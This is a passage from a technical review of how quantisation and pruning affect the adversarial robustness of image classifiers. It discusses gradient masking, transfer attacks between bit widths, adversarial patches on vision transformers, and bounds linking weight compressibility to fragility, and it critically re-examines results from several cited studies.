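When a network's input gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image because the sign of zero is zero, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. PGD with a random start never moves from that start, so it only adds random noise. This most extreme form of gradient masking makes the network look immune, although its adversarial examples may be as close to the original images as before.

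The usual way around it is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds as normal when it computes its answer, but the backward pass treats rounding as if it had a slope of one. Lin and colleagues write it as

$$y = x + \text{stop\_gradient}\left[Q(x) - x\right].$$

$y$ equals $Q(x)$, but its derivative with respect to $x$ is one because the software treats the bracket as a constant. Quantisation-aware training needs the same method because it would otherwise have no gradient either.

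A slope of one is wrong for any single activation, because its rounded value either stays the same or jumps by a full step. But in the example with step 0.1, rounding did not alter the average change, which corresponds to a slope of one. The estimator is therefore a reasonable guide to the combined effect of many activations, though it becomes less accurate as the steps get coarser.

Comparing a white-box attack with a transferred one can reveal gradient masking, because the white-box attack should do more damage. If it does less, as with Matachana and colleagues' quantised CNNs on CIFAR-10, the gradients it uses are probably misleading. Lin and colleagues used this check on an earlier defence that quantised activations after a tanh function. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, and made the transferred examples on a separate VGG-16 with the same kind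 of training. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Network | No attack | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

The tanh network's 20-point robustness advantage over the full-precision network under the white-box attack is false, because the transferred attack lowers the tanh network's accuracy further than the white-box attack does. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, which leaves the white-box attack almost no gradient to follow. The ReLU6 network uses equally coarse rounding but shows no such reversal, which suggests that the straight-through estimator worked there. Under transfer, both quantised networks keep about 75% of their clean accuracy and the full-precision one keeps 79%, so 2-bit quantisation slightly reduced robustness in this test.

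If a white-box attack doesn't account for gradients hidden by quantisation, its failure is little evidence that the network is robust. The results in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, by Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), should be checked for this problem. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.015, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 8.0% for the full-precision network, from 71.8% to 15.5% with post-training quantisation, and only from 74.9% to 58.6% with quantisation-aware training. If rounding itself blocked the attack, both quantised networks should have resisted it. The difference between them must come from the training or from how the attack obtained its gradients, and an attack transferred from the full-precision network would help to show which.

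Another comparison also suggests that this PGD attack was weak. Guesmi and colleagues' adversarially trained full-precision network still classified 74.5% of images correctly at a budget of 0.03, less than four points below its clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues' PGD-trained network fell from 86.6% to 44% at almost the same budget. The networks differ, but a gap that large makes the 74.5% figure doubtful.

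### Attacks on 8-bit hardware

Networks on small chips usually run in 8-bit integers, and the chip provides no gradients. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked two such CNNs by transfer. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other decides whether a photograph contains a person (the Visual Wake Words task). They sent 50,000 images to the target, recorded only the predicted labels, and trained a full-precision substitute to reproduce them. On CIFAR-10, the substitutes agreed with their targets on about 83% of images. They then used FGSM and PGD on the substitutes to compute adversarial examples for 1,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255. They repeated the experiment with 32-bit versions of the targets.

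| Task | Attack | 8-bit accuracy, before and after | 32-bit accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3 → 38.0 | 84.8 → 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3 → 50.0 | 84.8 → 51.1 |
| Visual Wake Words | PGD | 86.1 → 75.7 | 86.5 → 74.4 |
| Visual Wake Words | FGSM | 86.1 → 73.4 | 86.5 → 75.5 |

Quantisation made almost no difference. On Visual Wake Words, FGSM did slightly more damage to the 8-bit network and PGD slightly more to the 32-bit one. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute these small gaps to randomness in the attacks. Sampling error could also explain them, since an accuracy near 75% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The attacks were weak against both networks on this task, perhaps because the substitutes were only about 70% to 72% accurate.

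Huckelberry and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Their table doesn't support this, because the attack works equally well on the 32-bit networks. Quantisation instead changes the performance of the rival attacks, whose results they took from *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024). ZOO, which estimates slopes by changing the image slightly and comparing the model's scores, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.3% to 24.7% at 32 bits but had no effect at 8 bits, where accuracy stayed at 87.5%. Gradient masking can therefore defeat even an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, because a small enough change to the image can leave every score of an 8-bit network unchanged, making the estimated slope zero.

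The label-only Boundary Attack reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 6.5% and the 32-bit network's to 7.7%, so the 8-bit network still has plenty of adversarial examples. However, the attack's changes to the images were larger for the 8-bit network (0.08 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm) than for the 32-bit network (0.01). *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) also reports that direct attacks on quantised networks needed more distortion. Either the adversarial examples lie further from the original images or the attacks more often miss the near ones. The transfer results favour the second explanation, since at 8/255 the two versions fail equally often.

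Costa and Pinto found a clearer effect of 8-bit rounding when they transferred PGD examples from 32-bit networks. As the perturbation grew, the accuracy of 32-bit and 16-bit networks fell smoothly, but that of the 8-bit network fell in steps, and only after the perturbation passed a threshold. They conclude, as Lin and colleagues do, that quantisation erases small disturbances and can amplify larger ones. This result and that of Huckelberry and colleagues could both be right if 8/255 is above the threshold. An 8-bit network may resist very faint transferred attacks but gain nothing against those of ordinary strength.

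### Transfer between bit widths

Several studies report that attacks transfer poorly between versions of a network with different bit widths. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) attributes this to quantisation shift, in which the target rounds a clean activation and its attacked version to the same level, removing the adversarial effect. This covers the 0.26 case in the example above but not the 0.24 case, in which rounding enlarges the effect. The other common explanation is gradient misalignment, in which the source's gradient points in a different direction from the target's.

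Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, ran the broadest comparison of attack types. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at full precision and at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, and an eight-layer CNN on MNIST at the same precisions. They transferred five kinds of attack between all the versions. For each pair, they used 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, so errors on unperturbed images could not distort the comparison. They repeated each test three times.

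Transfer was poor for all five attacks, including some that almost always fooled their source model. The universal perturbation transferred better than FGSM, but its $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, twice FGSM's 0.05. One simple explanation for the Boundary Attack's failure is that it looks for a minimal change, and such attacks tend to transfer poorly. Shrestha and Großmann instead argue that the perturbation points the wrong way because the attack starts from a random image and moves towards the original. But the target model receives only the final image, so the path to it is irrelevant.

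The clean accuracies suggest that these experiments measured more than the effect of rounding. The full-precision ResNet-20 classified 89.1% of images correctly, the 16-bit version 84.2% and the 2-bit version 86.5%. Rounding to 16 bits is far too fine to lower accuracy by five points, and the 2-bit network should not be more accurate than the 16-bit one. The differences must come mainly from the quantised training procedure or from chance variation between training runs. Shrestha and Großmann also tested attacks crafted on the ResNet-20 versions against other networks, and found that they transferred no better to ResNet-44, a deeper network with the same architecture, than to a CNN with a different architecture.

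Yang and colleagues' ImageNet results also suggest that both training and rounding matter. They produced low-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with quantisation-aware training and attacked them with MI-FGSM at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the success rate against targets of each bit width.

| Source | Target | 32 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
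| ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | ResNet-34 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | ResNet-34 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-18 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | ResNet-18 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 95.3 |

Attacks made on the full ResNet-34 fool the 8-bit version 99.2% of the time, as the inheritance view predicts. Against the 5-bit version, the rate drops to 78.8%, hardly more than the 76.8% for attacks made on a different network, ResNet-18. Going from 5 bits to 2 makes the rounding far coarser but lowers the rate by only another two points. Attacks made on the 2-bit version fool the 5-bit one 98.1% of the time.

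Attacks transfer better within two groups of networks, those with 32 or 8 bits and those with 5 bits or fewer, than between them. This is evidence against coarse rounding as the cause of poor transfer, because rounding should also make attacks transfer poorly between the 2-bit and 5-bit versions. A shared training history within each group would explain the pattern, though Yang and colleagues attribute the losses in transfer to quantisation shift and misaligned gradients.

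Their tests of post-training quantisation fit the training explanation. Attacks made on a full-precision VGG-16 fooled its 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions, which started from trained weights, between 99.8% and 99.9% of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, because the same attacks fooled a separate full-precision VGG-19 95.7% of the time, leaving little room for any difference to appear. A better test would be to retrain a network without rounding for as long as the quantised one, then compare how well attacks from the original transfer to each.

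Low-bit networks are also good sources of transferable attacks. In the table, the 2-bit ResNet-34 is a better source than the full-precision one against every version of ResNet-18. The 2-bit ResNet-18 is slightly worse than its full-precision version against ResNet-34 at 32 and 8 bits, but better at 5 bits or fewer. Shrestha and Großmann likewise found that universal perturbations transferred best from their 1-bit ResNet-20 and worst from the full-precision one. Some researchers have proposed combining networks of different bit widths as a defence, on the grounds that attacks won't transfer between them. Attacks from the 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled each version of ResNet-34 at least 87.3% of the time, which suggests that such a combination would offer little protection.

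The Quantization Aware Attack builds on this. Yang and colleagues fine-tune a 2-bit network for one pass through the training data, alternating between 2-bit and full-precision activations while keeping the weights at 2 bits. They also alternate the activations while computing the attack, so the perturbation has to work with both. With ResNet-34 as the source and MI-FGSM as the base attack, the average success rate against nine quantised ImageNet networks rose from 81.9% to 93.7%. Against an 8-bit ResNet-50, it rose from 76.6% to 91.1%.

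Against seven ordinary full-precision networks, the average rose from 58.2% to 79.1%. Yang and colleagues list the same numbers under ResNet-18 in another table, where ResNet-34's gain is about 15 points, so one of the tables has the wrong labels. The gain is substantial either way, but it is smaller with a stronger base attack that also uses random image transformations. That attack already reached 94.1% against the quantised networks and rose to 97.7%.

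The reason for the improvement is less clear. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine between the source's gradient and those of 16 targets, and the average rose only from 0.118 to 0.125. By Demontis and colleagues' first-order formula, that rise increases the attacker's gain by about 6%. Yang and colleagues also found that the loss changes more gently around adversarial examples made on low-bit networks, so a slightly different target is more likely to misclassify them too. But by this measure an ordinary 2-bit ResNet-34 is as smooth as the fine-tuned one, whose adversarial examples transfer better. Alternating between two states may itself help, because it keeps the attack from fitting either too closely.

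### Adversarial patches

Guesmi and colleagues argue that quantisation weakens faint pixel changes but not patches, because a high-contrast patch produces activations too strong for rounding to erase. They computed patches on 32-bit CNNs with two methods, LAVAN and GAP, then applied them to quantised networks. On CIFAR-10, patches made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a 32-bit ResNet-56 84.2% of the time and a 2-bit version 75.2% of the time.

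The paper's summary gives success rates above 70% even at 2 bits, but some rates in its tables are lower. On ImageNet, LAVAN's success against ResNet-34 fell from 97–99% at 32 bits to 50–56% at 2 bits, depending on patch size. On CIFAR-10, GAP's success against VGG-16 fell from 95.7% to 48.9%. The 32-bit rates come from attacking the source model itself, so part of each fall is the usual loss in success when an attack is transferred to another model.

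Patches do not clearly survive quantisation better than pixel changes either. Yang and colleagues' MI-FGSM examples fooled a 2-bit ResNet-34 76.7% of the time on the same dataset. The comparison is rough, because the two studies quantised their networks separately and the pixel changes had a generous budget of 16/255, but it still counts against the claim that patches have an advantage.

Guesmi and colleagues' defence, QADT-R, trains a network on patches made under simulated quantisation, switches the bit width during training and adds random disturbances to the gradients. They report that it lowers attack success by up to 25% compared with earlier defences. The disturbances are meant to hinder the attacker's optimisation, which is another way to mask gradients, so patches made on an undefended network test this defence better than patches made on the defended one.

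### Quantised vision transformers

Transformers are harder to quantise than CNNs because a uniform step fits several of their activations poorly. The softmax in each attention layer produces weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 across all tokens, so with 197 tokens, including the class token, the average weight is about 0.005. A 4-bit quantiser covering 0 to 1 has a step of 0.067 and rounds everything below 0.033 to zero, so it would erase the weights of a head that spreads its attention evenly. With 8 bits, the step is 0.004 and most of the attention pattern is preserved. The outputs of GELU, the activation function in the two-layer networks, never fall below about −0.17 but can be large and positive, so a range centred on zero wastes many of its levels. LayerNorm, which rescales each token, can give some channels much wider ranges than others, and a single step for the whole layer is then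 too coarse for the narrow channels.

*Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) measures the consequences for four small transformers of the same design, quantised with RepQ-ViT, a post-training method made for ViTs. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-22k is a larger dataset with about 22,000 classes, and DeiT3 is a later version of DeiT's training procedure.

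| Model | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, pretrained on ImageNet-22k | 82.7 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 65.3 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 81.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 66.9 |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-22k | 81.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 79.8 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 67.9 |

All four models are stable at 8 bits and nearly stable at 6. At 4 bits they lose 12 to 17 points, and the model that was weakest at full precision becomes the strongest. Kuang and Wong also tested how well each model's confidence separates ordinary ImageNet images from unfamiliar kinds of image. Between full precision and 4 bits, the average score on this test fell by 15.0 points for the ViT and 19.2 for the DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-22k. The versions trained only on ImageNet lost 9.5 and 12.0 points.

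None of these tests, including those on unfamiliar images, used adversarial examples, so stable accuracy at 8 bits does not show that an attack would work as well as before. The figures still matter when measuring attacks on 4-bit transformers, because the 4-bit DeiT misclassifies 32% of clean images, compared with 20% for the original, which would bias a comparison of raw success rates.

Guesmi and colleagues attacked quantised transformers, but only with patches. They computed the patches on full-precision models and applied them to 8-bit versions made by post-training quantisation. LAVAN's success rate fell from 93.6% to 64.8% on DeiT-B and from 91.8% to 62.1% on Swin-S, and GAP's fell by about 25 points on each model. These drops are large given that this quantisation barely changes a transformer's clean accuracy. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found 99% transfer from full-precision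 to 8-bit CNNs.

Clipping could be responsible. Calibration on ordinary images sets a range for each activation, and a patch may push activations far outside it. Guesmi and colleagues tried two ways of setting the range, one that covers the most extreme calibration values and one that cuts them off. The second clips more, so it should protect the models better if clipping is responsible. LAVAN's success rate did fall on DeiT-B, from 64.8% to 61.5%, but it rose on Swin-S, from 62.1% to 63.7%. Differences this small may be due to chance, because the 32-bit rates for DeiT-B also differ by 3.5 points between the two sets of results, and calibration cannot affect a 32-bit model.

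Unlike most of the 8-bit CNN results, the patch results therefore suggest some real protection, though the cause is unclear. Testing the same 8-bit copies with pixel perturbations computed on the full DeiT-B would show whether the protection extends beyond patches. Attacking the copies directly, using the straight-through estimator, would show how much protection remains when the attacker accounts for the rounding.

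## Whether pruning weights removes weaknesses or concentrates them

Weight pruning deletes some weights, whereas quantisation rounds them all. In tests on CNNs, pruned networks have mostly been about as easy to fool as their full models, though some of these tests had little chance of detecting a difference. Pruned networks might still be easier to fool because, according to Barsbey and colleagues, networks that are easy to prune are very sensitive in a few directions. Their experiments support this for networks trained to be prunable, including ViTs, but offer less evidence about the effect of pruning an ordinary network.

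### What each kind of pruning deletes

Unstructured pruning multiplies the weights $\theta$ by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, so the pruned model computes $f(x; M \odot \theta)$. In magnitude pruning, the mask for weight $n$ is

$$M_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\theta_n| < \gamma, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To reduce the number of weights by a factor of $p$, the engineer chooses the threshold $\gamma$ so that a share $1 - 1/p$ of the weights fall below it. Pruning by a factor of 4 deletes 75% of the weights. Global pruning uses one threshold for the whole network, while layerwise pruning sets one for each layer.

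A linear model shows why magnitude pruning might do little to stop transferred attacks. Its gradient with respect to the image is its weight vector $w$, and the pruned copy's gradient is $M \odot w$, where $M$ is the binary pruning mask. The cosine between the two gradients is $\|M \odot w\|_2 / \|w\|_2$. By Demontis and colleagues' first-order formula, an attack from the full model keeps that same share of the white-box gain.

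If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, deleting the half with the smallest magnitudes gives a cosine of 0.96, because those weights make up only 7% of the squared length of $w$. Deleting a random half gives 0.71. With one weight in 32 left, the cosine is 0.45 for magnitude pruning and 0.18 for random pruning. These figures are only a rough guide to deep networks, where errors build up from layer to layer and retraining changes the remaining weights.

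Structured pruning often ranks neurons, filters or heads by the total magnitude of their weights and deletes the lowest. Low-rank approximation deletes directions instead. The singular value decomposition expresses a weight matrix as the sum

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

The matrix scales an input's component along direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and points the result along direction $u_i$. The engineer keeps only the $k$ terms with the largest singular values. ViT-Base's query matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and keeping 64 terms reduces this to 98,304 numbers, one-sixth as many.

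The largest singular value is the most by which a matrix can lengthen any disturbance. Deleting rows, columns or small singular values never raises it, but deleting scattered weights can. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

lengthens a disturbance by a factor of at most 1.43. Magnitude pruning deletes the −0.9 first, and the maximum rises to 1.62. Structured pruning can make a single matrix more sensitive in this sense only if retraining then enlarges the remaining weights.

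### Pruned CNNs under attacks from the full model

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four CNNs they had trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They fine-tuned the networks after each round of pruning. They computed seven kinds of attack on the full models, then tested the pruned copies on the same images. The table shows ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they ranked the filters by their $\ell_2$ norm.

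| Attack | Full model | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 70.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.3 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| DeepFool | 37.1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 33.8 |
| Universal perturbation | 15.6 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| FGSM | 15.4 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| PGD | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

Accuracy under DeepFool rises and falls with clean accuracy, staying between 47% and 49% of it in all four columns. The pruned copies were often more accurate than the full models, which Vora and colleagues attribute partly to the fine-tuning. The full models had trained for only ten passes through the data, so they probably had room to improve.

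Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness, but their PGD results provide little support for this. They list a PGD budget of 0.3, which is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Under this attack, the full ResNet-50 was already less accurate than random guessing among ten classes (10%), so a pruned copy could hardly do worse.

They also tested attacks made on ResNet-50 against the other three architectures and their pruned copies. Under every attack, removing filters by $\ell_2$ norm changed a model's accuracy by less than five points. This reveals little, because the attacks were not specific enough to ResNet-50. DeepFool examples made on ResNet-50 reduced its own accuracy to 37.1% and that of the unpruned MobileNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 to between 41% and 43%. An attack that harms unrelated networks almost as much as its source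 would also fool a pruned copy, even if pruning had moved its decision boundary a long way.

One result departs from the pattern. When Vora and colleagues ranked DenseNet-121's filters by their distance from the geometric median and removed 10% of them, the model's accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, rose from 4.5% to 18.6%. With 20% removed, accuracy fell back to 3.9%. They attribute the rise to the way their software schedules pruning. Because the gain disappeared at the next pruning level, it is not evidence that pruning protects the model.

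### Deleting the weights an attack relies on

Differences are easier to see with a smaller perturbation budget. In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) used ten-step PGD at 8/255 on four CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned weights by magnitude, by gradient or at random, reducing their number by factors of 2 to 32, and fine-tuned each network for 40 epochs.

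With the conventional methods, attacks from the full model transferred reasonably well at low compression factors, as Zhao and colleagues had also found. Accuracy under these attacks usually rose with compression up to a point and then fell. The linear model suggests that this happens because heavier pruning turns the copy's gradient away from the full model's, which weakens the attacks, but eventually the damage to clean accuracy outweighs this benefit. Attacks computed directly on the pruned networks worked better than transferred ones, and compression had no consistent effect on the success of these direct attacks. Rounding the pruned networks to 8 bits as well made almost no difference to transfer.

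O'Brien Weiss and colleagues then tried to block transfer deliberately. Their greedy adversarial pruning (GAP) computes adversarial examples $x^{adv}$ on the full model and gives each weight the score

$$s(\theta_n) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_{\theta_n} \mathcal{L}(f(x^{adv}; \theta), y).$$

GAP deletes the weights with the lowest scores, those for which a small increase would most raise the loss on adversarial examples. Applied globally, GAP made all four networks resistant to attacks from the full model at every compression factor, and their accuracy under these attacks was never far below their clean accuracy. Layerwise GAP usually damaged the network so badly that it could not relearn the task.

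Attacks computed directly on the GAP networks still succeeded, so GAP does not protect against an attacker who can extract the model from a device. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues conclude that GAP changes the set of adversarial examples but does not eliminate them.

GAP's resistance to transferred attacks may not come from the way it targets weights. Deleting a weight changes it by $-\theta_n$, so to first order the loss on adversarial examples changes by $-\theta_n$ times the gradient with respect to that weight. GAP's score ignores the weight's sign, so it can delete a negative weight with a large positive gradient, which raises the loss that GAP is meant to lower. GAP also deletes many large weights and keeps many small ones, which would change the gradient's direction more than magnitude pruning does. Random pruning also resisted transferred attacks well at low compression factors, although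 it lost accuracy quickly as compression increased.

The choice of images also favours GAP. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used adversarial versions of training images both to compute its scores and to measure transfer. The mask may therefore suit those examples, and attacks on unseen test images would be a harder test.

An attacker who knows about GAP could also apply it to a public copy of the full model and attack the result. *RaPA* (2025) already prunes random parameters from the source model to make targeted attacks transfer better. A perturbation that works across many pruned versions of a source model cannot depend heavily on any one weight, so it may be more likely to work on a pruned target.

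### Why an easily compressed network may be fragile

Barsbey and colleagues start from how unevenly a network distributes the magnitude of its weights. They call a vector $\theta$ compressible if its $k$ largest entries account for nearly all of it:

$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \tau.$$

The vector $\theta_k$ keeps the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the others to zero, so $\tau$ limits the share that compression loses, measured in the $q$-norm. (The paper's symbol for $\tau$ is $\epsilon$.) The spread $\beta$ is defined so that the $k$-th largest entry is $1-\beta$ times as big as the largest. When $k = 2$ and $q = 1$, the vectors (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 2/14, or 14%, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of 0.

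The same definition covers two kinds of compression. It measures how easily an engineer could delete whole neurons when it is applied to the total magnitude of each row in a matrix, and how well a low-rank matrix would replace the original when it is applied to the singular values.

To derive a bound for the singular values, let $W$ be an $h \times h$ matrix whose $k$ largest singular values make up a fraction of exactly $1-\tau$ of the total.

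1. Each of these $k$ values is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so together they are at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$.

2. They also add up to $(1-\tau)\sum_i \sigma_i$, so $\sigma_1$ is at most $\frac{1-\tau}{k(1-\beta)}\sum_i \sigma_i$.

3. The sum of $h$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{h}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. For singular values, that square root equals the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the Euclidean length of all the weights taken together.

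The result is

$$\|W\|_2 = \sigma_1 \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F.$$

For a fixed Frobenius norm, the bound rises as fewer directions dominate and as less of the total lies outside them.

Two 64 × 64 matrices can have the same Frobenius norm but amplify a disturbance by different amounts. If the first has 64 singular values of 1, its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{64} = 8$. If the second has four singular values of 4 and 60 of zero, its norm is also $\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 8$. A disturbance of length 0.1 in any direction keeps that length after the first matrix, but the second can stretch it to 0.4.

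An input of length 1 in a random direction has a root mean square length of 1 after either matrix. The largest disturbance an attacker can cause with the same budget is therefore 10% of that length after the first matrix and 40% after the second. The attacker reaches 40% by finding one of the second matrix's four strong directions.

For the first matrix, the upper bound gives the correct value of 1. For the second it gives 16, four times too high. A rising upper bound does not prove that the true value rises, so the argument also needs a lower bound, which Barsbey and colleagues supply in an appendix:

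$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\tau^2}{k}}\,\|W\|_F \le \|W\|_2.$$

This gives exactly 1 and 4 for the two matrices, but it is informative only when $\tau$ is below $1/\sqrt{h}$. For a matrix of width 768, as in ViT-Base, this requires less than 3.6% of the total to lie outside the dominant directions. The lower bound therefore guarantees high sensitivity only for matrices that are very close to low rank.

To get from one layer to a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant, the measure of amplification that Defensive Quantization also limits. They consider fully connected networks with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and so never lengthens a disturbance. The Lipschitz constant is then at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. That product is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer sends the disturbance in exactly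 the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. An alignment factor $A(l)$ of at most 1 for each pair of neighbouring layers corrects for this:

$$L \le \prod_{l} \|W^l\|_2 \prod_{l} A(l).$$

Substituting the earlier bound for each $\|W^l\|_2$ links the Lipschitz constant $L$ to compressibility. For a binary classifier with logistic loss, an attack with $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon L\|C\|_2$, where $C$ is the weight vector of the final classifier.

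Barsbey and colleagues checked this on networks with two hidden layers, varying the rank of those layers. The networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about ten times the loss the attacks actually added, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

Pruning scattered weights and pruning neurons can have opposite effects under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Under this budget, a matrix can amplify a perturbation by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A row of 64 weights of 1/8 has a sum of 8, while a row with a single weight of 1 has a sum of 1, although both have the same Euclidean length. Concentrating magnitude in a few rows therefore increases sensitivity, but sparsity within a row reduces it. In experiments, a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero offset the harm from compressible neurons under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It did not offset the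 harm when the concentration was in the singular values.

### Tests on transformers and universal perturbations

Barsbey and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers by fine-tuning a pretrained ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and a small pretrained Swin on SVHN. They added a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They then attacked the unpruned models with AutoPGD at 2/255. The table shows percentage accuracy.

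| Strength of penalty | ViT, no attack | ViT, attacked | Swin, no attack | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin result is the clearer of the two because clean accuracy falls by only 1.4 points while robust accuracy falls by 30, so ordinary errors cannot explain the loss. At penalties up to 0.005, both models lose less than three points of robust accuracy, so mild pressure towards compressibility seems nearly harmless and the damage seems to come at higher penalties.

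A ViT that Barsbey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 11.1% at an attack budget of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. At the budgets in most transfer studies, an ordinary ViT fails under white-box attack however evenly it spreads its weights. Added fragility therefore makes a practical difference mainly for small-budget attacks and for adversarially trained models, in which Barsbey and colleagues found the same decline at the standard budget of 8/255.

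They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They fine-tuned a version with a ViT image encoder on captioned photographs, using penalties of different strengths, then had it classify ImageNet images from the class names alone. Robust accuracy again fell as the penalty grew, though they plotted the results without listing the values. A firm that downloads a compressible encoder and reuses it could therefore inherit the weakness, even on a task the encoder wasn't trained for.

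The experiment on universal perturbations comes closest to testing the mechanism. An attack on a single image can exploit any direction in which the loss rises steeply at that image, but a universal perturbation has to work on most images. The dominant directions of a weight matrix are the same for every image, so Barsbey and colleagues predicted that compressible networks would be vulnerable to universal perturbations, while networks whose weights were merely larger would not.

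One experiment compared two series of fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first series, the neurons became more compressible while the Frobenius norm stayed fixed. In the second, the norm increased without any penalty. Attacks on individual images became more successful in both series, but universal perturbations became more successful only in the first. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. Training it on universal perturbations made its dominant filters more equal in size than training on ordinary adversarial examples did.

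An attacker can find the sensitive directions without the network's gradients. In an example with one image, NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores the network returns for randomly altered images, settled on a dominant direction in about 200 steps. PGD, which uses the gradient itself, did so within six.

These results suggest that some attacks, such as a universal perturbation computed on a full model, should transfer well to its low-rank copy, because low-rank approximation keeps the dominant directions. This is an inference, because in the experiments each network was attacked separately, and perturbations from a full model were not tested on its pruned version.

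### Trained to be compressible versus pruned afterwards

Most of these experiments compare unpruned networks that differ in how compressible they are, rather than one network before and after pruning. The two 64 × 64 matrices show why these comparisons differ. Keeping only four of the first matrix's singular values, each equal to 1, leaves the largest stretch at 1 but reduces the Frobenius norm from 8 to 2. Only training that enlarges the remaining weights could turn the result into the second matrix.

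Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, an ordinary one and a compressible one trained with a penalty of 0.1, and then deleted filters from both. Before pruning, the ordinary network had better clean and robust accuracy. As they deleted more filters, both accuracies collapsed in the ordinary network but fell much less in the compressible one, though it never matched the unpruned ordinary network. An engineer who has to prune heavily may therefore get a more robust model by starting with the compressible network.

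They also pruned an adversarially trained network without any such penalty, then fine-tuned it. As pruning increased, its robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. This is the most direct evidence that pruning and retraining an existing network can add fragility. The test does not separate the effects of the two steps, and Barsbey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is itself a source of vulnerability. Fine-tuning an unpruned copy in the same way would show how much of the loss comes from each step.

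The result is compatible with the earlier findings of Vora and colleagues and O'Brien Weiss and colleagues that pruning changed little. They pruned ordinary CNNs, which had little robustness to lose at the budgets used, while an adversarially trained network has much more.

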